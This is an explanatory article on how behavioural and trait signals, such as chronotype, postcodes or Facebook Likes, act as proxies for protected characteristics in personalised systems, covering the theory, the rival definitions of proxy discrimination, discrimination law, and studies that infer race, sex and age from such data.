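# Proxy variables in algorithmic personalisation: how traits and behaviour can stand in for protected characteristics

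## What proxy variables are and how personalised systems use them

A proxy variable is a signal that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it in a decision. Protected characteristics are attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Personalised systems are software that uses data about people's traits and behaviour to choose adverts, prices, health prompts or chatbot answers for each person. These data often differ between groups, so a company that keeps no record of race or sex can still treat racial groups, or men and women, differently.

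A sleep-coaching app can personalise its messages without asking about race or sex, by asking whether the user is a morning or an evening person and timing the messages to suit. *Using Personality Traits and Chronotype for Personalized Feedback* (Nguyen, 2018) describes SleepHealth, a working app for college students that times its messages by chronotype, the body's natural leaning towards earlier or later hours. Users fill in a questionnaire, on which a score below 22 marks an evening type and a score above 44 a morning type. Evening types get an email on Tuesday evening suggesting a reasonable bedtime, and morning types get one on Wednesday morning about avoiding screens before bed and caffeine after 5pm. Nguyen chose these pairings by what the report calls an "intuitive approach".

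Those rules don't refer to any demographic group. Whether they end up favouring one depends on who tends to be an evening person and who is free to go to bed when the email arrives.

A trait signal is a measure of a fairly stable disposition, such as chronotype or personality. A behavioural signal is a record of what a person does, such as clicks, purchases, hours of phone use or missed appointments. A contextual constraint is a circumstance, such as a work schedule, that limits what a person can do regardless of their traits or wishes. The three are much harder to tell apart in data than in their definitions.

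### From recorded signal to prompt and back again

Most personalised systems follow the same cycle. They record signals, infer a trait or score from them, apply a decision rule, deliver an intervention, observe the response, and adjust the rule accordingly.

Personalised systems have come to rely less on asking people about themselves and more on recording what they do. Kohl, Davey and Eisler (2019), in *Data-Driven Personalisation and the Law*, describe how, after Netflix introduced streaming, subscribers' star ratings came to matter less than what they watched. Health coaching has changed in the same way. In 2026 Google replaced its Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes an AI coach. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, complained that the AI remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data.

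The system then turns the record into a trait or a score. Oura, which sells a sensor ring, assigns each wearer one of six chronotypes without a questionnaire. According to Oura's *Body Clock and Chronotype*, the app uses the past 90 days of activity, body temperature and sleep data, and needs at least 30 sleeps of more than three hours. Such inferences can be wrong. *Automated continuous chronotyping from a daily calendar using machine learning* describes a classifier that used the timing of 142 users' daily activities to tell morning types from evening types. It reached an AUC of 0.70, which means that, given one person of each type, it would rank the pair correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

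Even accurate sleep records reflect a person's obligations as well as their body's preferred sleep times. *Chronotypes in the US* therefore uses the midpoint of sleep on work-free days, since many people cut their sleep short to get to work. Oura acknowledges that work schedules and family responsibilities can influence a wearer's rhythm. So an apparent trait may partly reflect circumstances, and a system may classify someone as an "evening type" partly because they work late.

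Some systems can match similar users without anyone having to label what they have in common. Collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also liked", matches a user to others with similar histories and recommends what those others chose.

The next step is the decision rule, which health researchers describe in unusually explicit terms because they run trials on it. They call an app that adapts its support during everyday life a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates the parts with an example from a smoking study. A decision point occurs every two hours of the participant's waking day. The tailoring variable, the information used to make the choice, is the participant's self-reported stress. The decision rule uses it to select one of three options: a prompt to use a low-effort coping strategy, a prompt to use a more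 effortful one, or no prompt. A person can write such a rule by hand, as Nguyen did, but *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* notes that designers increasingly use AI methods to optimise it.

HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, shows how a system learns from the response. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe it in the standard notation. At each decision time $t$ the app observes a state $S_t$, which may include the time of day, the user's location, recent activity and the weather. It takes an action $A_t$, here sending a walking suggestion or staying silent. It then receives a reward $R_t$, a number that the algorithm tries to make large, and that number depends on the user's later steps. The first deployment did no learning. It sent suggestions at random, with a 60% chance at each decision time,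 and the researchers compared step counts over the following 30 minutes. In the second and third deployments an algorithm estimated, for each user separately, the expected reward from each action in each state,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid S=s, A=a],$$

and used the estimates to decide how likely it should be to send the next suggestion. The reward combined the logarithm of the 30-minute step count with a term for the suggestion's later effects, which the researchers had worked out from the first deployment.

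One person produces very little data, so designers draw on information from other people. They may carry over assumptions from an earlier deployment, as the HeartSteps team did, or pool all users' data and learn a single rule. Gazi and colleagues point out that pooling makes early decisions more stable but risks biasing them towards the population average. That average mostly reflects other users, so it poorly describes a small group that responds in an unusual way.

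The learning step also can't always distinguish between different reasons for ignoring a suggestion. One user may ignore an evening suggestion out of irritation and another because she is halfway through a shift, but the algorithm records few steps for both. Unless the state includes the work schedule, it will learn in both cases that the suggestion is hardly worth sending. HeartSteps had some protection against this because its designers kept the probability of sending a suggestion away from both zero and one, largely so that they could analyse the data afterwards. A commercial product without a minimum probability could stop sending the suggestion altogether.

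### Two routes to a gap between groups

A gap between demographic groups can arise through correlation or constraint. These mechanisms differ enough that a check for one can completely miss the other.

In the correlation route, the signal differs between groups, so a rule based only on the signal treats the groups differently. Kohl and colleagues describe an African American subscriber who complained that Netflix had advertised the comedy *Like Father* to her with an image of two Black actors who had relatively minor roles in it. Netflix denied racial targeting and said that its artwork reflected what subscribers had liked before. Kohl and colleagues think the denial was probably truthful. Even so, if viewing history differs by race, artwork based on it will also differ by race, whatever anyone at the company intended.

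Chronotype can also be a proxy for age. In Oura's figures for its own members, almost 70% of those aged 55 and over are morning types, while 18-to-25-year-olds are evening types, so an app that times messages by chronotype is to some extent timing them by age. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives a higher-stakes example in which a bank trains a model on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The model links a certain postcode to frequent defaults, and the bank refuses applicants from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals disproportionately affect a particular racial group. Computer scientists use the term "redundant encoding" for cases like this, where the other data in effect contain the protected characteristic.

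From the 1930s, maps in the United States and Canada had red lines drawn around poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods to mark them as unsuitable for loans. This practice, known as redlining, let lenders turn down Black applicants knowing only their addresses. It produced lasting economic disparities between neighbourhoods, so an address can still carry information about race and wealth. Critics now use the term "digital redlining" when software reproduces the pattern, whether or not it uses geographic data.

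The constraint route does not require the trait to be correlated with the group. Suppose two groups contain the same share of evening types, and the app sends every evening type a prompt at 10pm to wind down. People at home sleep 20 minutes longer as a result, while people on a night shift gain nothing. If 10% of the evening types in the first group work nights and 40% do in the second, the average gain is 18 minutes in the first group and 12 in the second. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar for any prompt that assumes a free evening.) An auditor who compared only the prompts each group received would find nothing wrong, because they were the same.

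Let $G$ be the group, $S$ the signal, $A$ the action and $B$ the benefit to the person. Correlation means that the distribution of $S$ depends on $G$, and the distribution of $A$ then usually does too. Under pure constraint, $S$ and $A$ are independent of $G$, but the expected benefit for a given signal and action, $\mathbb{E}[B \mid S, A, G]$, depends on $G$.

Designers can unintentionally build assumptions about people's daily routines into a system. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) describes the first HeartSteps study, a 42-day trial with 44 healthy sedentary adults. The app could send suggestions at five times a day, corresponding to the morning commute, mid-day, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner, a schedule that suits someone who works office hours. Participants chose the clock times themselves, which helps,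 but the app also treated anyone who was driving or already walking as unavailable and sent them nothing. Both exclusions are sensible, but they would leave a bus driver out of reach for much of the working day.

More sophisticated coaching does not necessarily remove the unevenness. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) compares generic advice with plans that draw on simulations of how a user's health measures might change. Assessors preferred the simulation-based plans for all five user profiles, but by different margins. They preferred them in 40 of 50 comparisons for people with several health risks, and in 30 of 50 for people who were very active and short of sleep. Some plans for the second group included advice to walk more, which they hardly needed. The profiles describe health and habits, so the result is not evidence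 of a gap by race or sex. It does show how plans can be better on average but more valuable to some groups than others, though 50 comparisons or fewer per profile is a small sample.

The two routes can also combine. When night workers don't respond to the 10pm prompt, an app that learns from responses lowers its estimate of how useful the prompt is to them and sends them fewer. The difference in benefit then leads to a difference in treatment.

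### Other meanings of "proxy"

Writers on algorithms also use "proxy" to mean a measured outcome that stands in for the outcome of interest. A hospital that wants to find the patients with the greatest health need might predict health spending instead, because its billing records don't show need. But some people need care and don't get it, so their spending can understate their need. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example from hiring, in which an employer wants a model to pick out "good" employees and defines them as those who are rarely late. Poorer people may be late more often because they live further from work and suffer more from traffic and bad public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the definition puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

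Health apps rely on outcome proxies throughout. HeartSteps counts steps in the half hour after a suggestion because it would take months to find out whether a single suggestion improved someone's health. An outcome proxy is the target the model optimises, whereas a proxy variable is one of its inputs, so removing suspicious inputs does not fix a bad target.

Auditors also use "proxy" to mean a deliberate estimate of race. If a lender has no record of its customers' race, nobody can measure a racial gap in outcomes directly. An auditor can instead estimate each customer's probable race from their surname and where they live, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and compare outcomes using those estimates. The auditor wants these data to be closely linked to race, although the same link would be a concern in the lender's own model.

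### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Citizens Advice's *Indirect discrimination* gives the example of a hotel that turns a guest away because he is gay. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people who share a protected characteristic "at a particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. It can be unintentional. Acas, the British workplace advice service, lists eight characteristics that indirect discrimination covers: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation.

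A sleep app that refused to coach anyone over 60 would be treating people worse because of their age. An app that applies the same chronotype rule to everybody, but benefits one ethnic group less, may be discriminating indirectly. Proxy discrimination is not always indirect, because an organisation can also deliberately use a proxy to discriminate. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that this is harder to detect than open discrimination.

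The Acas list of protected characteristics does not include occupation or working hours. A prompt that is useless to night workers therefore raises an issue of indirect discrimination only if a protected group is more likely to work nights. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes more generally that a system may sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic, and that most discrimination statutes do not cover such sorting, even when it is unfair.

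US law calls direct discrimination disparate treatment and indirect discrimination disparate impact. Federal liability for disparate impact now depends on the product. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, issued a rule in 2026, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, the agency argues that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit a test based on effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that the rule does not change state discrimination laws. A lender that scores applicants by postcode could therefore face a federal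 disparate impact claim over its mortgages but, under the new rule, not over its car loans, though some states would still allow one.

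## Theory: how a decision can follow group membership it never sees

A lender can score applicants by postcode without giving its model any data on race. Leaving protected characteristics out of a model's inputs in the hope of equal treatment is called fairness through unawareness. It often fails because the other data can still contain much of the same information about race or sex, which is known as redundant encoding.

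### How weak signals add up

Many pieces of data can together predict a protected characteristic even if each is only weakly related to it. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One visit is poor evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together can predict it much more accurately.

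The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, which Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, applies to lending data in its odds form:

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid X)}{P(Z=0\mid X)} = \frac{P(X\mid Z=1)}{P(X\mid Z=0)} \times \frac{P(Z=1)}{P(Z=0)}$$

Here $Z=1$ means the person belongs to the group, and $X$ is the signal. The fraction just after the equals sign is the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more common the signal is among members than among non-members.

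Suppose a group makes up 20% of users, so the odds of membership start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A signal that is 1.5 times as common among members as among other users raises the odds to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. If a user shows ten signals of this strength, and the signals are independent of one another both inside and outside the group, the odds become $0.25 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 14.4$, or a probability of about 94%.

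Real signals overlap, which weakens this result. Someone who reads one parenting website probably reads others, so a visit to a second one adds little information. If the ten signals were exact copies of each other, the probability would stay at 27%. If they carried as much information as five independent signals, it would reach 65%.

The 94% also applies only to a user who shows all ten signals, and few people do. If 60% of members and 40% of non-members show each signal, a missing signal is as strong evidence against membership as a present one is for it. A typical member shows six signals and lacks four, which gives a membership probability of only 36%. With a hundred signals, a typical member shows 60 and lacks 40, and the probability is above 99%. A long behavioural record can therefore indicate membership much more reliably than a short one, even if every entry is equally weak evidence.

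Designers may not know that their data contains information about group membership. *Classification* notes that a model can predict gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy. It also describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. The model would probably beat random guessing, because DNA contains information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries. The model would be relying on ancestry without anyone having intended it, and deleting a few genetic markers wouldn't prevent this.

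Proxy capacity is how well one could reconstruct a protected characteristic from a signal. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal the characteristic only in combination. Their example is a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age establishes that someone is male, but the two together do. An auditor who checks features one at a time would miss a complex proxy.

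Averages can also hide a simple proxy. Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 US census records for 48,842 people. They compared sex with "relationship to the householder" using mutual information, which in their account runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The score was only 0.271, even though two of the possible relationships, "husband" and "wife", reveal sex almost perfectly. It is low because other values, such as "not in family", are much less informative about sex. Sharma therefore defines a feature's capacity by its most revealing value or range of values.

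Whether a signal has enough capacity to count as a proxy also depends on the population where the model is used. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) imagines a signal that has no correlation with a group in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta.

### Why a model uses the encoding

Proxy capacity concerns what a model could do with a signal. Proxy use occurs when a model actually relies on a signal with high proxy capacity to reach its output. Weerts and colleagues point out that an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a set of face photographs, but that doesn't mean every facial recognition system trained on them uses that information to anyone's disadvantage.

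Ordinary training can lead to proxy use without anyone intending it. Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on a signal $X$ and on group membership $Z$,

$$Y = a + bX + cZ + \varepsilon,$$

and that membership is related to the signal by

$$Z = k + dX + u,$$

where $d$ is the slope of $Z$ on $X$, and the leftover terms $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are uncorrelated with $X$. A model without access to $Z$ has to predict $Y$ from $X$ alone. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

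$$Y = (a + ck) + (b + cd)X + (cu + \varepsilon).$$

So the model gives $X$ the coefficient $b + cd$, where $b$ is the signal's own predictive effect and $cd$ is the effect it has by indicating the group. Statisticians call $cd$ omitted-variable bias.

Suppose a lender predicts default from whether an applicant lives in a certain district. Members of a minority make up 60% of applicants there and 20% elsewhere, so $d = 0.4$. Living in the district adds one percentage point to the risk of default ($b = 0.01$), and belonging to the minority adds five ($c = 0.05$), perhaps because earlier lenders charged its members more. Without data on group membership, the model adds $0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.03$, or three points, for living in the district, two of which come from the minority's larger share of applicants there.

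The model gives everyone in the district the same score. It overestimates the risk of a majority applicant there by three points and underestimates the risk of a minority applicant elsewhere by four points.

An auditor with group data can add $Z$ back into the model and check whether the coefficient on $X$ changes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) suggests this as a way for insurers to meet New York's requirements on proxies. Tschantz warns that the result can depend on the learning method. Ridge regression, a common technique that discourages large coefficients, splits the weight equally between two features that predict the outcome equally well. Each then looks like a proxy for the other, and determining which one is the proxy requires outside knowledge.

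Leaving out the protected characteristic can still reduce gaps between groups. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) trained models with and without it on two US census datasets and one of Swiss jobseekers. Leaving it out reduced the gap between groups in favourable predictions by 15% to 80%. Accuracy never fell by more than 1% and sometimes rose.

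That need not contradict *Classification*, which says that when data has a great many features, a model will find a redundant encoding of the attribute and end up essentially equivalent to one given the attribute itself. With fewer features, the encoding may be incomplete, and a simple model may not be able to recover all of it.

Höltgen and Oliver also show how including an explicit group variable can make things worse. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, applies the same adjustment to every member of a group, which matters most for people near the cut-off. In their example, a model used only education and sex to predict whether New Yorkers earned at least $50,000. Women needed an education score of 22 for a favourable prediction, and men needed 20. Removing sex from the model gave everyone the same cut-off and reduced accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

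### When strong proxies produce a gap

If $c$ is zero, $cd$ is zero however large $d$ is. A strong proxy should therefore matter only if group membership helps to predict the recorded outcome, either because the groups really differ or because the records are biased.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran experiments that fit this well. They used seven datasets, five of tabular records and two of medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's examples. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's positive outcomes, such as a high income, to negative. They left the test data unchanged and ran each experiment ten times.

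They measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other data. They scored that model by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their main measure of unfairness was the gap between the groups in true positive rate, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the first model correctly identifies.

In most comparisons, removing the disadvantaged group's examples from the training data made surprisingly little difference to the gap between groups. The largest increase was in the Adult data, where the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes grew from 8 to 21 percentage points when the training data contained no women.

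Label bias mattered much more, but mainly where the proxies were strong. The table gives Ceccon and colleagues' results for the datasets with the strongest and weakest proxies. All figures except the AUC are in percentage points.

| Predicted outcome and group | Proxy strength (AUC) | Group difference in recorded outcome | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped |
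|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-ray, by sex | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, by marital status | 0.989 | 38 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low-crime community, by race | 0.985 | 55 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| High income, by sex | 0.935 | 20 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| No reoffending, by race | 0.694 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.682 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

A model can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, but with the original labels the gap was only one point. Men and women had nearly the same rate of disease, so knowing a patient's sex hardly helped predict it. When the researchers changed a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative, sex became useful for predicting the altered labels, and the gap rose to nine points.

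Weak proxies limited the gap between the groups but didn't always limit the harm. In the employment data, the model couldn't reliably distinguish people whose labels were wrong from the rest, so it became less likely to identify employed people in both groups.

Two of the strong-proxy datasets had gaps of more than 30 points before anyone changed a label. The recorded outcomes in those datasets already differed by 38 and 55 points, so these gaps don't show that proxies are enough by themselves. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell from data whether such a difference in outcomes is an error in the records or a real difference between the groups.

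They also tested the role of proxies directly, by removing the features most correlated with the protected characteristic one after another. This weakened the effect of label bias on both datasets for which they plot results, and more so in the income data, where the proxies were stronger to begin with.

The two kinds of damage also interacted. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of training entirely than when it was included. The difference was smaller than its standard deviation in five of those six, so this is weak evidence that excluding the group helps, but better evidence that adding badly labelled examples may not help.

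### Three lending rules and the rival definitions

Researchers agree that proxy discrimination involves more than correlation, but disagree about what else it requires. Their definitions are easiest to compare using one example. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that uses zip codes, the US equivalent of postcodes, to decide on home loans. Two of the zip codes are mainly white and two are mainly Black. The bank also records whether each applicant seems very interested in a loan, which is unrelated to race.

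For simplicity, suppose that the zip codes are completely segregated and have equal numbers of applicants, and that half the applicants in each are very interested. The bank could adopt any of these rules, the last of which is a slightly tidied version of one in the paper:

- The redlining rule approves everyone in the white zip codes and nobody in the Black ones.
- The suburb rule approves everyone in one white and one Black zip code, both suburban.
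- The masked rule approves the very interested applicants in the white zip codes and the less interested ones in the Black zip codes. The bank appears even-handed, but its offers to Black applicants go to people who are unlikely to accept.

Comparing approval rates by race exposes only the redlining rule. Under the other two, the bank approves half of each group.

Datta and colleagues look for proxy use inside the program. They find it if some intermediate step is strongly associated with the group and also influences the output, meaning that changing the step's result while keeping everything else fixed can change the decision. The masked rule contains a step that checks whether the applicant's zip code is a Black one. The result matches the applicant's race, and changing it reverses the decision, so this is proxy use. The suburb rule checks only whether the zip code is suburban, which is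 unrelated to race, so it isn't proxy use.

A step counts as a proxy only if it predicts the group and the group also predicts it. Without the second condition, the suburb rule would also count as proxy use, because a zip code predicts race. Race doesn't predict which of two zip codes someone lives in, so the zip code as a whole is not a proxy under this definition.

For real models, which rarely contain perfect proxies, Datta and colleagues replace both conditions with degrees. They measure association between a step $X$ and the group $Z$ by

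$$1 - \frac{H(X\mid Z) + H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the step's result for one person is replaced with that of another person drawn at random. For the masked rule it is 0.5, because half the time the other person is of the other race.

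This approach requires access to the model's code, and the verdict can depend on how that code is written. Datta and colleagues prove that a definition of proxy use based only on what a model computes, and not on how it computes it, cannot have all four properties they consider natural. Their method can also miss a proxy made up of many separate expressions, each with little influence. This is a serious gap for personalised systems, where group information may be spread across hundreds of clicks.

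Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their first example is admissions at Berkeley, which overall admitted a lower proportion of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and when the figures were adjusted for this, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus and colleagues call the choice of department a resolving variable if we accept it as a legitimate reason for the difference.

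They offer two ways to judge a graph. A sceptic objects to every causal path from the protected characteristic to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it. A path that no such variable blocks is "unresolved discrimination". Someone with what they call a benevolent viewpoint permits every path except those that run through a variable the analyst has labelled a proxy. On this second view, a predictor $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values $p$ and $p'$ of the proxy $P$,

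$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')).$$

The $do$ operator means setting the proxy by intervention, as if the bank could move applicants to a different zip code at random, and letting anything the zip code affects change with it.

Suppose that race affects where people live, and that the analyst labels the zip code a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues and Datta and colleagues then disagree about two of the three rules:

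| Rule | Approved, white / Black | Datta: proxy use | Kilbertus: proxy discrimination | Kilbertus: unresolved discrimination, with no resolving variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redlining | 100% / 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suburb | 50% / 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Masked | 50% / 50% | Yes | No | Yes |

The suburb rule counts as proxy discrimination because moving someone from a suburb to the city changes the decision. If the analyst labelled "mainly white or mainly Black area" as the proxy, the suburb rule would no longer count. The masked rule doesn't count under either label, because half the applicants are approved wherever they live and the equation compares only overall rates. This seems to me the wrong result for a rule designed to keep Black customers away, though the sceptic's test catches it.

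The causal definition also explains why deleting a proxy can fail to remove its effect. Suppose that zip code $P$ affects savings $X$ with strength $\beta$, perhaps through house prices, and that the bank's score is $\lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$. Moving someone to a different zip code changes the score by $\lambda_P + \lambda_X\beta$ for each unit of $P$. Leaving out the zip code sets $\lambda_P$ to zero, but $\lambda_X\beta$ remains. To cancel it, the bank must keep the zip code in the model and set $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\beta$. If the zip code affected none of the other inputs, leaving it out would be enough.

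All this requires the correct causal graph, which may not be possible to identify from data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal structures can produce identical data even when only one of them contains unresolved discrimination.

Tschantz breaks these and other definitions into elements. These include capacity, use, the model's lack of direct access to the protected characteristic, a difference in outcomes between groups, and whether the model uses the signal because of its link to the group. The redlining rule has the first four, while the masked rule lacks the difference in outcomes. Tschantz finds no combination that is clearly both necessary and sufficient, and treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree. I find this more convincing than any single definition, though it gives auditors no cut-off.

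*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a newer definition that applies to individual decisions. It treats an explanation as a set of facts about a person that is enough to produce the decision. An explanation indicates proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected characteristic but, among real people, applies only to those who share that characteristic. In the paper's example, the facts that make a man a good credit risk hold only for men.

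### Signals that are also relevant

A signal can be closely correlated with a group and still be a good reason for a decision. Barocas and Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, argue that withholding such signals often removes information that justifiably bears on the decision. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that removing all group information from a model's internal representation of the data conflicts with most popular fairness criteria whenever group and outcome are related. Removing only some of it sometimes improved both performance and fairness.

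Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant, used to predict sickle cell anaemia. The variant is associated with race, so a definition based only on correlation makes the test a proxy for race, which is odd because the test bears directly on the disease. The omitted-variable approach handles this case well. Once the model has the test result, race should add little or nothing to the prediction, so $c$ is about zero and the test's coefficient is just $b$.

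Under the formal definitions, it is mostly up to a person to decide whether using a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues call this role a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert who judges each instance of proxy use. In a model they trained on Japanese credit data, for example, joblessness was associated with gender, but they note that a lender might justify using it. Kilbertus and colleagues leave the analyst to choose which variables are resolving and which are proxies. Sharma observes that lenders treat credit scores as acceptable even though the scores clearly differ between demographic groups.

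Prince and Schwarcz, whose account Weerts and colleagues summarise, would limit the term "proxy discrimination" to signals that are useful because of their link with the protected characteristic. It would be proxy discrimination, for example, if women drove more safely and a car insurer that couldn't observe driving used part-time work as a predictor because more women work part-time. Suppose instead that a hiring model uses the vocabulary of application letters to predict qualifications. If education improves vocabulary and also makes people less religious, the model will disadvantage religious applicants. Prince and Schwarcz would call this a more general kind of indirect discrimination, because vocabulary is useful here due to its link with education, and its link with religion is incidental.

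The coefficient check would not make the same distinction. Adding religion to the hiring model would still shrink the coefficient on vocabulary, because religion carries some information about education that vocabulary doesn't. An auditor could mistake this for evidence that vocabulary was standing in for religion. Adding education itself would help the auditor tell whether it was, if the employer had recorded education accurately.

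Accepting a signal as relevant can also hide discrimination. *Classification* describes an employer who deliberately sets excessive educational requirements for a job, knowing that one group is less likely to meet them. An auditor who treated education as a legitimate reason and compared only applicants with the same education would find no gap between the groups.

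## Prediction studies: how much traits and behaviour reveal about group membership

To measure how well other data can stand in for race, sex or age, researchers train a model to predict these characteristics from the data, then check its predictions. The best-known early example is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The study used data from 58,466 American volunteers, recruited through a Facebook app, who had an average of 170 Likes each. The researchers reduced 55,814 different Likes to 100 underlying patterns, used regression to predict each characteristic from those patterns, and tested the predictions on users left out of the fitting.

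The model reached an AUC of 0.95 for telling Black users from white users and 0.93 for telling men from women. Predicted age correlated with actual age at 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. Women made up 62% of the sample. The researchers judged the race of 7,000 users from their profile pictures and counted 73% as white and 14% as Black.

Few of the useful Likes explicitly revealed group membership. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on popular but less informative ones, such as Britney Spears. Among 500 users with at least 300 Likes each, accuracy improved as the model received more Likes, though each additional Like improved it less.

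### What an AUC of 0.90 means

Kosinski and colleagues write that their model could tell gay men from straight men "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, which means that the model correctly ranked a randomly chosen gay man and a randomly chosen straight man 88% of the time. But a company's users don't come in such pairs, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

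$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \text{share classified correctly} = \Phi(d/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below $x$, and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to 82% classified correctly, and an AUC of 0.88 to 80%.

In a group of 1,000 men with the same share of gay men as the sample, the model would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 straight men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight. Someone who knew nothing about the individual men could call them all straight and be right 95.7% of the time.

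The share of correct guesses means little without the base rate, which here is the share that would be correct if every guess were the largest group.

### Purchases, media and time use

*Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) drew equal numbers from the two groups it compared, so the base rate was 50%. Its main source was a commercial survey of between 15,000 and 22,000 Americans a year, with over 7,000 items on what people bought, used or owned. A model using these answers could tell white from non-white respondents about 79% of the time in 1992 and 87% in 2016. Owning a pet and using baking products were among the best signs of being white. Other signs, such as having a washing machine or air conditioning, may reflect income more than taste.

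Answers to the same survey, which asked about lipstick, predicted sex almost perfectly. They did so even after the researchers dropped every item that could predict sex more than 75% of the time by itself. A company that removed only the obvious proxies from data this rich would therefore do very little to prevent sex from being inferred.

But most companies have thinner data. In 2004, 76% of women in the survey said they used lipstick or lip gloss, but only 21% of women in a separate dataset of scanned purchases had bought any. The purchases no longer predicted sex perfectly.

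Attitudes and names were less revealing. In 2016, answers to 83 questions on social attitudes identified race 75% of the time and sex 69% of the time. A baby boy's name identified whether his mother was white 65% of the time. Films, television and magazines together distinguished rich from poor about 80% of the time.

Bertrand and Kamenica studied time-use diaries from people in full-time work. Men's and women's days became much more alike between 1965 and 1995, even outside working hours, and the difference has stayed about the same since. How well a signal works as a proxy can therefore change over time.

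### Apps, adverts and wrist movements

In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Alipay, a Chinese payment app that also hosts thousands of smaller "mini-apps". They recorded which mini-apps people opened and how they tapped and scrolled, then trained a model on 200 users and tested it on 219,426 others. The model predicted seven attributes, including sex, age group and marital status, with an average accuracy of 65.2%.

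The paper compares this result with random guessing, which would average about 44%. Always naming the most common category would be a tougher comparison, averaging about 55%, because some categories cover most of the users (69.7% were married and 79% had no vehicle). Against that baseline, the model's advantage is 10 percentage points instead of 21.

The model could classify some people much more confidently than others. It was at least 90% confident on 16.1% of records, and it was right on 95.5% of those. It could identify older users partly by how they used the app, since they tapped less overall and pressed the back button more. A personalised system could choose to act only on its confident guesses, so modest average accuracy gives less protection to people the model can classify confidently.

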